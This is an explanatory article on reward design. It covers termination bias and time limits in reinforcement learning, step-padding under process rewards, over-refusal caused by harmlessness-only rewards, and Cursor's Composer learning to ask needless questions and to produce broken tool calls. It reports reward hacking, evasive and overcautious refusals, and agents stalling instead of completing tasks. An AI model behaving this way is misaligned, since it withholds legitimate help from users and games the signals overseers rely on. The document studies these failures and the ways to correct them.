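| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Negative, same for every step | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Agents with the positive reward failed almost everywhere, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. The constant negative reward contained no information about the expert, but agents trained with it still solved Empty, where finishing the task is the only way to stop the penalties. In GoToDoor, agents with the same reward went to the nearest door. About a quarter of the nearest doors are red, which matches the 25% success rate that Jena and colleagues report from training, though the final policies did somewhat better.

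The absorbing-state reward worked poorly where an episode could end in several ways. The agent enters the same absorbing state after a success or a mistake, and the reward for that state can make up a large part of the return, so the agent has little incentive to end the episode in success rather than in a mistake. The comparison is limited because Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method with a different training algorithm, and each result comes from only three training runs.

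The neutral reward isn't a general solution either. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, compared eight reward formulas on six standard robot and walking tasks. On Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, three simulated bodies that must keep moving without falling, the neutral reward produced normalized returns of about 0, while the positive formula produced 1.0 to 1.1. On HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length, all eight formulas worked.

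Kostrikov and colleagues had already described a likely cause. An untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so the discriminator's output D is low and nearly every step has a negative reward at first. The agent then learns to end the episode early, before it has learned to imitate the expert. In practice, a reward formula that can take either sign still produces termination bias early in training.

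The two corrections may work best together. When Orsini and colleagues added the absorbing state, the neutral formula did best in every environment with demonstrations from trained agents, including Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. With human demonstrations, the positive formula did best. A designer therefore needs to know how episodes end and what value the ending is given before choosing the sign of the reward.

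### Time limits and true endings

The value of ending can also be wrong because of how the algorithm learns, even if the reward is right. Many algorithms maintain an estimate V(s) of the return an agent can expect from state s. After a step that earns r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate towards

r + γV(s′)

If the episode has truly ended, there are no future rewards to count, so the target is just the final step's reward, r. A time limit is different if designers use it only to restart training from fresh situations, because the rewards would have continued if the training program had not stopped the episode.

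Suppose each step costs 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and training restarts after 100 steps. An agent that stays in one place forever has a true value of −100. If the algorithm treats the restart as an ending, one visit in every hundred to that place appears to have no future. The estimate then settles where

V = −1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V

which gives about −50. Now suppose the agent could also finish the task by a laborious route that returns −70. Finishing is better than staying put, but the faulty estimate makes staying put look better. The error halves the apparent cost of running out the clock. With a reward of +1 per step, it makes continuing look worth 50 instead of 100, so an agent that should keep going may stop too readily.

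Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time limit in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). If the limit exists only for training, the algorithm should still count the estimated future value at the cutoff. If the limit is part of the task, the episode really ends at the cutoff, and the agent needs to know how much time remains. The 30-minute limit in StarCraft II is the second kind because the rules awarded a tie when it expired, so changing the value estimate would not have removed the reason to play for a tie.

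"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" uses a small grid to show why it matters whether a time limit is part of the task or exists only for training. One corner has a goal worth 50 points and another has a goal worth 20. Each move loses 1 point, staying still loses nothing, and an episode lasts at most three steps. If the limit is part of the task, the best policy is to go to the nearest goal within reach and stay still if neither can be reached. If the limit exists only for training, the agent should head for the goal worth 50. Staying still in the same position can therefore be right or wrong, depending on which kind of limit it is. A standard agent that neither knew the remaining time nor counted value past the cutoff learned neither policy. It always headed for the closest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time.

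An agent can learn not to act just because it can't tell how much time is left. In another of their examples, an agent can wait for no reward or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it receives a reward of -1 on every remaining step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment. An agent that doesn't know the time left can't learn this plan, so its best option is never to jump.

Pardo and colleagues found a similar failure with the Hopper robot when they limited episodes to 300 steps and removed discounting. An agent that could not see the remaining time learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for remaining upright. An agent that could see it hopped forward and then lunged just before the end, which gained extra distance but would have made it fall if the episode had continued. When they instead treated the time limit as part of training but not part of the task, an agent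 trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

The length of the time limit also matters. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines tasks in which the agent should reach a goal as quickly as possible. The researchers counted how often an initial policy reached the goal within 20,000 steps under different time limits. The limits that produced more early successes also led to better final performance. An agent that never reaches the goal has no evidence that finishing is possible, so a poorly chosen limit can leave it stalling even when the reward favours a quick finish.

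### Language models that do not finish

A language model usually controls when its response ends, as Yang and colleagues explain. Many training methods score only the final answer, so the model gets no direct reward for continuing. Some methods also score intermediate steps, using a process reward model trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. The model is then rewarded per step again, which gives it an incentive not to finish.

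Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, using rewards for each step. When they summed the rewards in the usual way, training collapsed almost at once. In one example, a response had three steps that planned an approach and six that carried it out, some of them wrong. The planning steps received high rewards, so the update made them more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely. The model learned to write only the planning steps, without solving the problem.

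If every planning step earns a reward of 0.5, three steps add up to 1.5 and ten to 5, so a model trained on the sum gains by adding steps. Training on the lowest reward among the remaining steps removes this incentive, because the minimum is 0.5 in both cases and another step can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Models trained on the minimum reached results comparable to those of models trained on final answers, in 30% as many training steps.

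The change doesn't determine when a response should end. Cheng and colleagues also saw models reduce their answers to a single step or to none, and they countered the single-step case by changing the baseline. Their best model was trained with added checks of the final answer on 10% of the training problems. Scoring the outcome creates an incentive to complete the solution, which step scores alone may not do.

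Averaging the step rewards may not stop the padding. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the average step score and 60% to the overall verdict. Both the reward and the number of steps rose steadily during training. One problem that took the model 19 steps early in training took 39 later, because the model had split basic addition into several calculations. Adding steps doesn't by itself raise an average, but easy steps are likely to score well and reduce the weight of any doubtful one. If 18 of 19 steps are correct, the average is 0.95, and with 20 more correct steps it is 0.97. Under another of the rewards tested, solutions shrank to a single step when there was no penalty for this.

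These models still ended their responses. A 2026 course project at Stanford University produced a clearer example of an agent that avoided finishing, though in a much smaller system. A network with about 7,000 parameters directed a language model that repaired faulty Python programs. The network had at most 20 steps, and at each one it chose one of eight actions, such as editing the code, running the tests or terminating. Every version of the reward included 1 point for terminating when the tests passed. One version subtracted a penalty for the computing used. Another added small rewards for careful checking, such as 0.02 for running the tests after an edit and 0.05 for writing a valid new test.

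The rewards for checking were meant to encourage the network to verify its repairs. With these rewards, the network ran the tests on 31% of steps, compared with 8% for the version that penalized computing, and chose to terminate on 4%, compared with 19%. The average episode lasted 14.5 steps instead of 5.2. None of the five networks trained with the checking rewards solved any of the 29 held-out problems, while the version with a computing penalty solved about 78%.

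Early in training, four of the five networks learned to solve most of a smaller test set, but by about halfway through, all five solved none of it. They lost the ability after training had rewarded them for using it, so the task wasn't too hard for them. Limiting the reward for running tests to the first run after each edit didn't prevent the collapse, probably because other rewards for checking remained.

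The network could have earned more under this reward by collecting the small rewards for 19 steps and terminating on the last one, which would have added 1 if the tests passed. It received the step count as an input, so it had the information to do this. The result therefore looks like a local optimum in which the network learned to collect the frequent small rewards at the expense of the larger one. The project used only about 4,000 training steps per run and a single set of added rewards, so we can't tell from it how often larger agents would do the same.

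Long or repetitive behaviour is not enough to show that an agent is rewarded for staying in an episode. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* describes a trained language-model agent in a simulated household that moves back and forth between the fridge and the microwave without completing its task. The agent's reasoning ignores its current observations, which suggests that the cause is a failure to keep track of the situation. The paper proposes a penalty that encourages the agent to reach observations it hasn't yet seen, combined with a reward for completing the task.

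## Refusal when training rewards harmlessness

When a reward scores refusals above the answers a language model would otherwise give, training can teach the model to refuse requests it should have answered, which is called over-refusal.

### How a judgement about harm becomes a reward

Developers have no formula for harmlessness, so they train a second model to score it. One method starts with people who compare two responses to the same prompt and choose one. A preference model then learns to score responses the way people choose between them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the AI company Anthropic did this. If two responses, A and B, have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

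1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If responses A and B have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either one, and if A scores 2 points higher, about 88% of people would prefer A. The reward, given at the end of the response, is this score minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Bai and colleagues set the penalty so low that they thought it might be unnecessary.

If people compare responses only for harm, few responses will be rated better than a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that." A model only has to recognize harmful requests to use such a refusal well, while being helpful takes knowledge and skill, so Bai and colleagues expected models to learn harmlessness first.

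An even simpler reward can come from a safety classifier that gives 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. A refusal then always earns 1, while an answer earns 1 only if it is safe, so the indifference point is 1, as in training that only penalizes mistakes. On prompts the model always answers safely, the reward favors neither choice. But a habit of refusing risky requests can spread to harmless ones, much as penalties on hard trivia questions stopped models from answering easy ones.

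Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that optimizing against a learned reward usually improves responses at first, but further training leads to reward hacking. They list overcautious responses among its typical results.

### Evasive assistants in 2022

In early work at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. They concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. Consistent with this, the trained model's harmlessness scores on prompts meant to provoke harm were near the top of the range in the human comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still within the ordinary range.

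The researchers' method of collecting data made this worse. For helpfulness, workers chose the better of two responses at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, because the researchers wanted to explore its weaknesses. A single comparison loses no information this way, since picking the worse response also identifies the better one. But the conversations grew worse with each choice, and after the first turn they contained no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, so the model could learn from them what to avoid but not what a good response would be.

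More data of the same kind would not have helped much if refusing was already the least harmful option. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the person out of it. In the meantime they trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which partly solved the problem.

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out in *Constitutional AI* to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive. They reported that the earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They attributed this to workers rewarding evasive responses.

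Their new method replaced human judgements of harm with written principles, though people still judged helpfulness. A model answered a harmful prompt, criticized its answer using one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. Another model then compared pairs of responses using the principles, and the researchers used these comparisons to train the preference model that supplied the reward.

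The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive", and workers rated it as more harmless than the older kind. However, the researchers had also changed the instructions, telling workers to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless responses, so the ratings partly measured evasiveness. Under these instructions, the older kind of assistant's harmlessness scores fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive, which had helped its scores under the old instructions.

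Constitutional AI removed much of the incentive to refuse, but a model trained too much could still learn stock responses that scored well on many prompts. Some models became overly harsh, and others told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did averaging over several principles and making the comparison labels less confident.

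### Two rewards for the same model

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) provides a direct test of how the reward affects refusal. The researchers, at the Chinese company Alibaba, had built a classifier called Qwen3Guard that rates text as safe, controversial or unsafe and also detects refusals. They used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with two different rewards. The safety-only reward was

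- 1 if the classifier rated both the model's reasoning and its answer as safe
- 0 otherwise

The hybrid reward added a helpfulness score, h, from a separate preference model:

- min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the answer was unsafe
- min(−5, h) if the answer was a refusal
- h otherwise

An unsafe response could therefore earn at most −10, and a refusal at most −5. Suppose each earns its maximum and a safe answer has a helpfulness score of 0. The indifference point is then (−5 + 10) / (0 + 10), or 0.5, so answering is better than refusing if the answer is more likely than not to be safe. With a helpfulness score of 10, the indifference point falls to 0.25. Under the safety-only reward, it is 1 regardless of helpfulness.

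The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. The researchers graded the model with WildGuard, a safety classifier, and Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, to avoid reusing the classifier used to train it. They also used WildGuard to count refusals.

| Mode and training | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking, original model | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
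| Without thinking, safety-only reward | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Without thinking, hybrid reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |
| With thinking, original model | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% |
| With thinking, safety-only reward | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| With thinking, hybrid reward | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% |

Because the two versions started from the same model, the comparison is strong evidence that the safety-only reward caused the refusals. It is weaker evidence of over-refusal, because the Qwen Team did not separate refusals of harmful prompts from refusals of benign ones. If the rate covers only the harmful prompts, refusing 96.6% of them may be mostly correct. If it covers all 2,210 prompts, the model refused about 2,135. Only 2,000 of the prompts were harmful, so it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign ones, or 64%. The same calculation with thinking gives at least 104, or about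 half.

Other tests suggest that the habit did not spread to every task. When answering without thinking first, the safety-only model scored 19.5% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 19.1% for the original model, so it was clearly still answering them. Its win rate on a general test of response quality fell from 9.5% to 8.5%.

The hybrid model's low refusal rate isn't clearly good either. All the training prompts were harmful, so the penalty for refusing applied even when refusal was the right response. WildGuard counted at most 6% of the trained model's responses to harmful test prompts as refusals. It rated nearly all the responses safe, so many were probably explanations or redirections, but Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% of the responses unsafe. Adding benign training prompts would have let the designers penalize only mistaken refusals.

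### Grading the output instead of the decision to refuse

OpenAI trained its earlier models to judge the intent behind a request and then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that this approach can be fragile. They gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a small pyrotechnic charge remotely. The model answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

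Their alternative, safe-completion training, grades what the response contains. It first teaches the model three ways to respond: a full answer, general guidance that leaves out dangerous details, or a refusal with reasons and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, and minor ones fall in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation for a refusal or a useful alternative. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

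| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| General answer without dangerous details | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Full answer with a minor violation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full answer with a severe violation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A stock refusal is now a poor choice, but a good refusal can still score higher than a dangerous answer because the helpfulness scorer doesn't give every refusal 0. If it did, a refusal would earn no more than the worst violation, and the model would lose no reward by attempting a full answer.

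To isolate the effect of the reward, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they used refusal training or safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Among safe responses, its answers were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts and more helpful by over a point on malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4.

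The largest gain therefore came on prompts that a model should usually decline. The scale gave a hard refusal 1 point and safety education 2, so a model could gain a point by refusing more informatively. The small gain on benign prompts is more relevant to over-refusal. A separate test on 620 prompts about biological risks, including some that only seemed dangerous, found equal safety and about half a point more helpfulness.

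Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's safety policy also preferred safe completions. They rated 90% of them safe, compared with 87% of responses after refusal training, and found them more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to give safe completions, was also safer and more helpful than o3, though the two models differed in many other ways. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe answer about biology, graders rated the harm moderate or high in 14.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for o3.

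*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method changes only how the model responds to requests it refuses, and leaves unchanged which requests those are.

### Tests with safe and unsafe prompts

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. Tests of over-refusal therefore include safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. XSTest, the first test built for this purpose, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording. OR-Bench extends the idea to 80,000 prompts. Several other sets now exist, and *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports results on five.

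A model's refusal rate on safe prompts can be misleading without its rate on unsafe ones. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse in a more supportive way. On XSTest, the trained model refused only 3.6% of the safe prompts, fewer than the original model, but it also refused only 17% of the unsafe prompts, down from 59%.

Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) notes that its safety score treats polite refusals as safe and so can't detect over-refusal. The paper adds a measure that counts any response that opens like a refusal, whatever follows. That measure would also count a response that begins with an apology and then gives useful help, so it could make safe completions look worse than they are.

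Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, compared 19 models on requests for help with protein design. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Each set kept the task the same and changed the target: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. The models' refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

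The overall refusal rate was a poor guide to how well a model distinguished risky prompts from benign ones. Weidener and colleagues also calculated Youden's J, which is 0 for a model that refuses every prompt and 1 for a model that refuses all the risky prompts and none of the benign ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting the riskiest prompts. A high J is not always desirable, though, because the researchers describe all these prompts as legitimate research. They used a separate set of 15 prompts to test requests that models should refuse.

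A refusal need not come from the model's training. In Weidener and colleagues' results, the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Claude models as for others, and 99.8% of the Claude refusals had the same recorded reason. They think Anthropic's service probably produced these refusals from a few templates, without the model reasoning about each case. In such cases, a developer can reduce over-refusal by changing a filter, without retraining the model.

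### Where models stood in 2026

Safety and over-refusal are still correlated in some tests. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused harmful prompts more often also tended to refuse harmless borderline questions more often, with a rank correlation of 0.836. On average, models refused 16.3% of harmless questions about hate and discrimination, compared with 3.3% of those that touched on illegal activities.

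*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no such relationship across 72 models that gave instructions to a simulated care robot. On average, the models refused 11.9% of benign instructions, and the safest ones refused no more than many less safe models. Within families that were already safe, however, the more cautious versions refused more benign instructions. The two studies may differ because borderline questions are harder to tell from harmful ones than routine care instructions are. Together they suggest that better models can be both safer and less likely to refuse benign requests, but that making a given model more cautious still leads it to refuse more of them.

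OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a model that handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer unnecessary warnings. OpenAI tested the model without its external safeguards, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model itself rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but that Fable 5.1's classifiers still blocked some benign uses. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had stricter classifiers, which at launch passed many biology and cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, even "What is protein?" triggered the switch. *Claude’s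 Benchmark Problems* reports that one independent evaluator saw the switch on about 8% of tasks, most of them science questions.

Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that by September Anthropic was promising 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. A drop that large shows how much an over-refusal rate can depend on the filter and the date of the test.

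### Refusals by agents with tools

Refusal can be more disruptive in an agent than in a chatbot. Weidener and colleagues note that if a model refuses one step of an automated protein-design process, the whole process stops. They cite an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every task, even though the tools they needed were available.

Access to tools can make models less cautious. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that they failed to refuse harmful requests more often when they could use tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The failure rate rose for every model on all three sets of prompts. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. A model's refusal rate in conversation may therefore overstate how often it will refuse as an agent.

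It is also harder to tell why an agent refused. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused by citing harm, a lack of necessary tools, or both. Qwen3-8B gave both reasons on about 12% of harmful prompts. The judge could count either reason as a refusal, so a high refusal rate might partly reflect missing tools. On a benign task, an agent that correctly reports a missing tool could look overcautious.

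*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) gives agents a separate tool for refusing, which makes refusals easier to identify. Under its judging instructions, an agent must refuse a harmful task at once, but is faulted for refusing a benign task, even one it cannot complete because its tools return errors. The instructions favour helping in ambiguous cases. These rules discourage an agent from using a safety refusal to avoid a difficult task.

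### When some over-refusal is worth accepting

Suppose that refusing a legitimate request costs 1 unit, helping with a harmful one costs H, and a request has probability q of being harmful. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

q > 1 / (1 + H)

Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, and let H be how many times more harm comes from answering a harmful request than from refusing a legitimate one. The values of H used here are invented. If H is 10, refusal is justified only when q exceeds about 9%. If H is 100,000, refusal is justified even when one request in 50,000 is harmful, although nearly everyone refused has a legitimate purpose. High over-refusal may therefore be reasonable when the possible harm is an attack on critical infrastructure, but not when it is an offensive joke.

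Anthropic made this kind of choice with Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a product manager at the company, describing the launch as "deliberately more conservative". In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic accepted that a new cybersecurity classifier would flag more benign requests during routine coding. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz defends such filters in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that if a strong model is too dangerous to release without them, users who now get the weaker model 5% of the time would otherwise get it 100% of the time.

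This argument depends on whether refusal prevents the harm. For many of the biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, someone refused by one model could have gotten an answer from another. Refusal prevents more harm when only one model has the dangerous capability, which was part of the case for restricting Fable 5. Weidener and colleagues consider it an open question whether strict biology filters block meaningful help to attackers or mainly obstruct legitimate research.

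Developers can also reduce the harm from each mistaken refusal. Passing a request to a weaker model, as Fable 5 did, still gives the user some help. Anthropic offers vetted users a version with fewer restrictions, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests only for users flagged as potentially high risk. Separate filters are easier to correct than a model's learned habits. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company consulted experts, rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should allow, and retrained it to block far fewer benign requests.

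## Asking questions instead of acting

A clarifying question ends an agent's turn without the agent attempting the task. The question is worth the user's time if the answer prevents a mistake, but an agent can also learn to ask because a question can't be marked wrong. Composer, a coding model from Cursor, learned to do this while real users were working with it.

### How Composer learned to ask

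Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments, where Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for correct, concise and well-engineered code. But a computer is easier to simulate than the person using it, so Cursor also trains the model on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor gives users the current version of the model, records how they respond and converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. Cursor then updates the model and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version that Cursor is about to update.

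Live training appears to have helped Composer 1.5. In a comparison on real users, it made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less common.

Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Because a bad edit could lower the reward and unwritten code could not, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wanted some of this behaviour, since Composer should ask about ambiguous requests and avoid editing too eagerly. But Jackson and colleagues write that, because of a quirk in the reward function, "the incentive never reverses", and the editing rate fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stop it.

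Cursor has not published the reward function, the quirk or the correction. Its account includes a chart of the editing rate but doesn't state how far the rate fell or how many of the questions were needless. The engineers could inspect and change the reward, which makes their explanation more credible than a guess from behaviour alone. But outsiders can't check that explanation or tell how much of the fall came from useful questions. According to the same account, Composer also learned to produce broken tool calls that kept likely failures out of training.

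Other parts of a reward could also encourage asking. In simulated training, Composer 2 receives a penalty that grows with the number of tokens, tool calls and turns it uses. A rollout that stops at a question is usually short, so it would incur little of this penalty. Cursor doesn't report that the penalty increased questioning, and its effect would depend on how the rest of the reward scored the question.

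### When a question is worth asking

The following model is an illustration, not Cursor's formula. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p if it acts now and with probability q if it first asks a question and gets an answer. Success pays 1, failure costs λ and the question costs c, which covers the user's time and the interruption. Acting now has an expected return of

p − (1 − p)λ = p(1 + λ) − λ

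Asking first replaces p with q and subtracts c. It is therefore worth asking when

(q − p)(1 + λ) > c

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, and a vague request gives it a 60% chance of success. Asking a question would raise that chance to 90% but carries a penalty of 0.2. Acting immediately returns 0.2 on average, while asking first returns 0.6. If the request is already clear, a question may raise the chance of success by only two percentage points, and the agent should act without asking unless the penalty for a mistake is very large.

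| Situation | p | q | λ | (q − p)(1 + λ) | Worth asking at c = 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request, moderate cost of failure | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Clear request, moderate cost of failure | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.04 | No |
| Clear request, very high cost of failure | 0.90 | 0.92 | 19 | 0.40 | Yes |

If the penalty per question, c, is zero, any question that improves the chance of success even slightly is worth asking, and a useless one doesn't reduce the reward. The agent still has to do the task after the answer, so it can't gain by asking forever.

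That changes if the reward treats the question itself as a final outcome worth 0. Editing is then better than asking only when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), the same threshold as for answering a question when errors lose points. If λ is 4, the threshold is 80%. When p is 60%, an edit returns −1 on average, so asking is better. If the answer raises p to 75%, an edit still returns −0.25 on average, so asking again is better.

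The comparison no longer includes q, the usefulness of the answer, so a question that settles the user's intention earns the same reward as one that asks for "more details". *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) argues that without a signal for reducing uncertainty, models tend to ask generic, safe questions that yield little information.

Training can then reinforce question-asking, as it can idling. With λ at 4, a group of two successful edits, one failed edit and one question has a mean reward of −0.5. The question therefore has an advantage of +0.5, even though most of the edits worked.

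### Costs, stakes and corrections

Decision theorists call the expected improvement from an answer the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). It also cites studies of office work and computer use in which the harm from an interruption depended on its timing. A single fixed c is therefore a simplification.

An agent can learn whether a question is worth asking without further training. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate what the user might want, simulate the possible answers to a question and calculate how much asking it would improve the final decision. The agent asked only if the improvement exceeded the cost of asking. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20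 combinations of task and question cost.

Asking is less valuable when the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards. For the vague request above, asking always carries a penalty of 0.2. If a wrong first attempt does no harm and a correction carries the same penalty, the average penalty for acting first is only 0.08, because the user has to correct the agent in 40% of cases. This assumes that a correction is as informative as an answer.

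*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with ambiguous questions in which users could correct the agent's answers. The agent asked less when users could make corrections, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods in the comparison.

They also tested household tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples from other users, their agent satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% while asking about five times as many questions, and an agent that always asked did about 6 points worse than theirs. Their agent asked all its questions before starting the task, so it didn't face the harder problem of deciding when to interrupt work under way.

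### Training models to ask well

Training that ignores the rest of the conversation can produce too few questions as well as too many. According to *CollabLLM* (2025), standard training from human feedback mostly rewards the immediate response, which gives a model little incentive to clarify what the user wants. The alternative to asking is then a response that looks complete, whereas for Composer it was an edit that might lose reward. *CollabLLM* instead simulates later turns and rewards each response for its estimated effect on the whole conversation, so a question can be rewarded for the better work that follows.

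Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put an explicit price on asking. One language model played the user and another the assistant. The assistant could answer, cover several interpretations or ask one clarifying question before answering. Its reward was

accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

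Accuracy ranged from 0 to 100, and the assistant saw both penalties, α and β, before each conversation. During training, α was 0, 2 or 20. The researchers sampled many conversations, found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward for each query and pair of penalties, and trained the assistant on the best examples of that sequence.

The experiments used two question-answering tests, AmbigQA on general knowledge and PACIFIC on financial documents. Clarifying questions asked in response to unambiguous queries give a rough measure of needless asking.

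| Test and model | Asked, ambiguous queries | Asked, unambiguous queries | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, prompted only | 67% | 65% | 16 | 33 |
| AmbigQA, trained | 40% | 26% | 20 | 41 |
| PACIFIC, prompted only | 18% | 5% | 55 | 70 |
| PACIFIC, trained | 43% | 21% | 66 | 80 |

On AmbigQA, the untrained model asked clarifying questions almost as often when the query was unambiguous as when it was ambiguous. Training cut the questions on unambiguous queries by more than half. On PACIFIC, training raised the rate of questions on unambiguous queries from 5% to 21%, and also raised the rate on ambiguous ones. These rates are averages over all the penalties for asking, including zero, at which the assistant had little reason not to ask. Even a policy that chose the best action in hindsight asked questions on about 16–20% of the unambiguous queries,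 so not all of these questions were mistakes.

The accuracy gains came from better answers and better questions as well as better decisions about when to ask. The effect of asking is easier to isolate in the untrained model. When Berant and colleagues forced that model to ask a question before each answer on PACIFIC, its accuracy rose from 52 to 63 on ambiguous queries but fell from 72 to 69 on unambiguous ones. A needless question can therefore make the answer worse, even if responding to it takes the user no effort.

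Raising the penalty for asking, α, from 0 to 20 also cut the trained model's rate of questions on AmbigQA from 55% to 18%. Stating the penalty in a prompt was much less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model without this training, asked more as the penalty rose, from 24% to 50%.

### Underspecified coding tasks

Coding offers a more direct test of whether questions help, because researchers can remove information from a task and run the finished code. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 real software issues and gave the full versions to a simulated user. Agents solved up to 74% more of the shortened issues when they had to consult this user than when they couldn't. The models of the time rarely asked questions unless required to. Most also struggled to tell shortened issues from complete ones, though Claude Sonnet 4 was 89% accurate.

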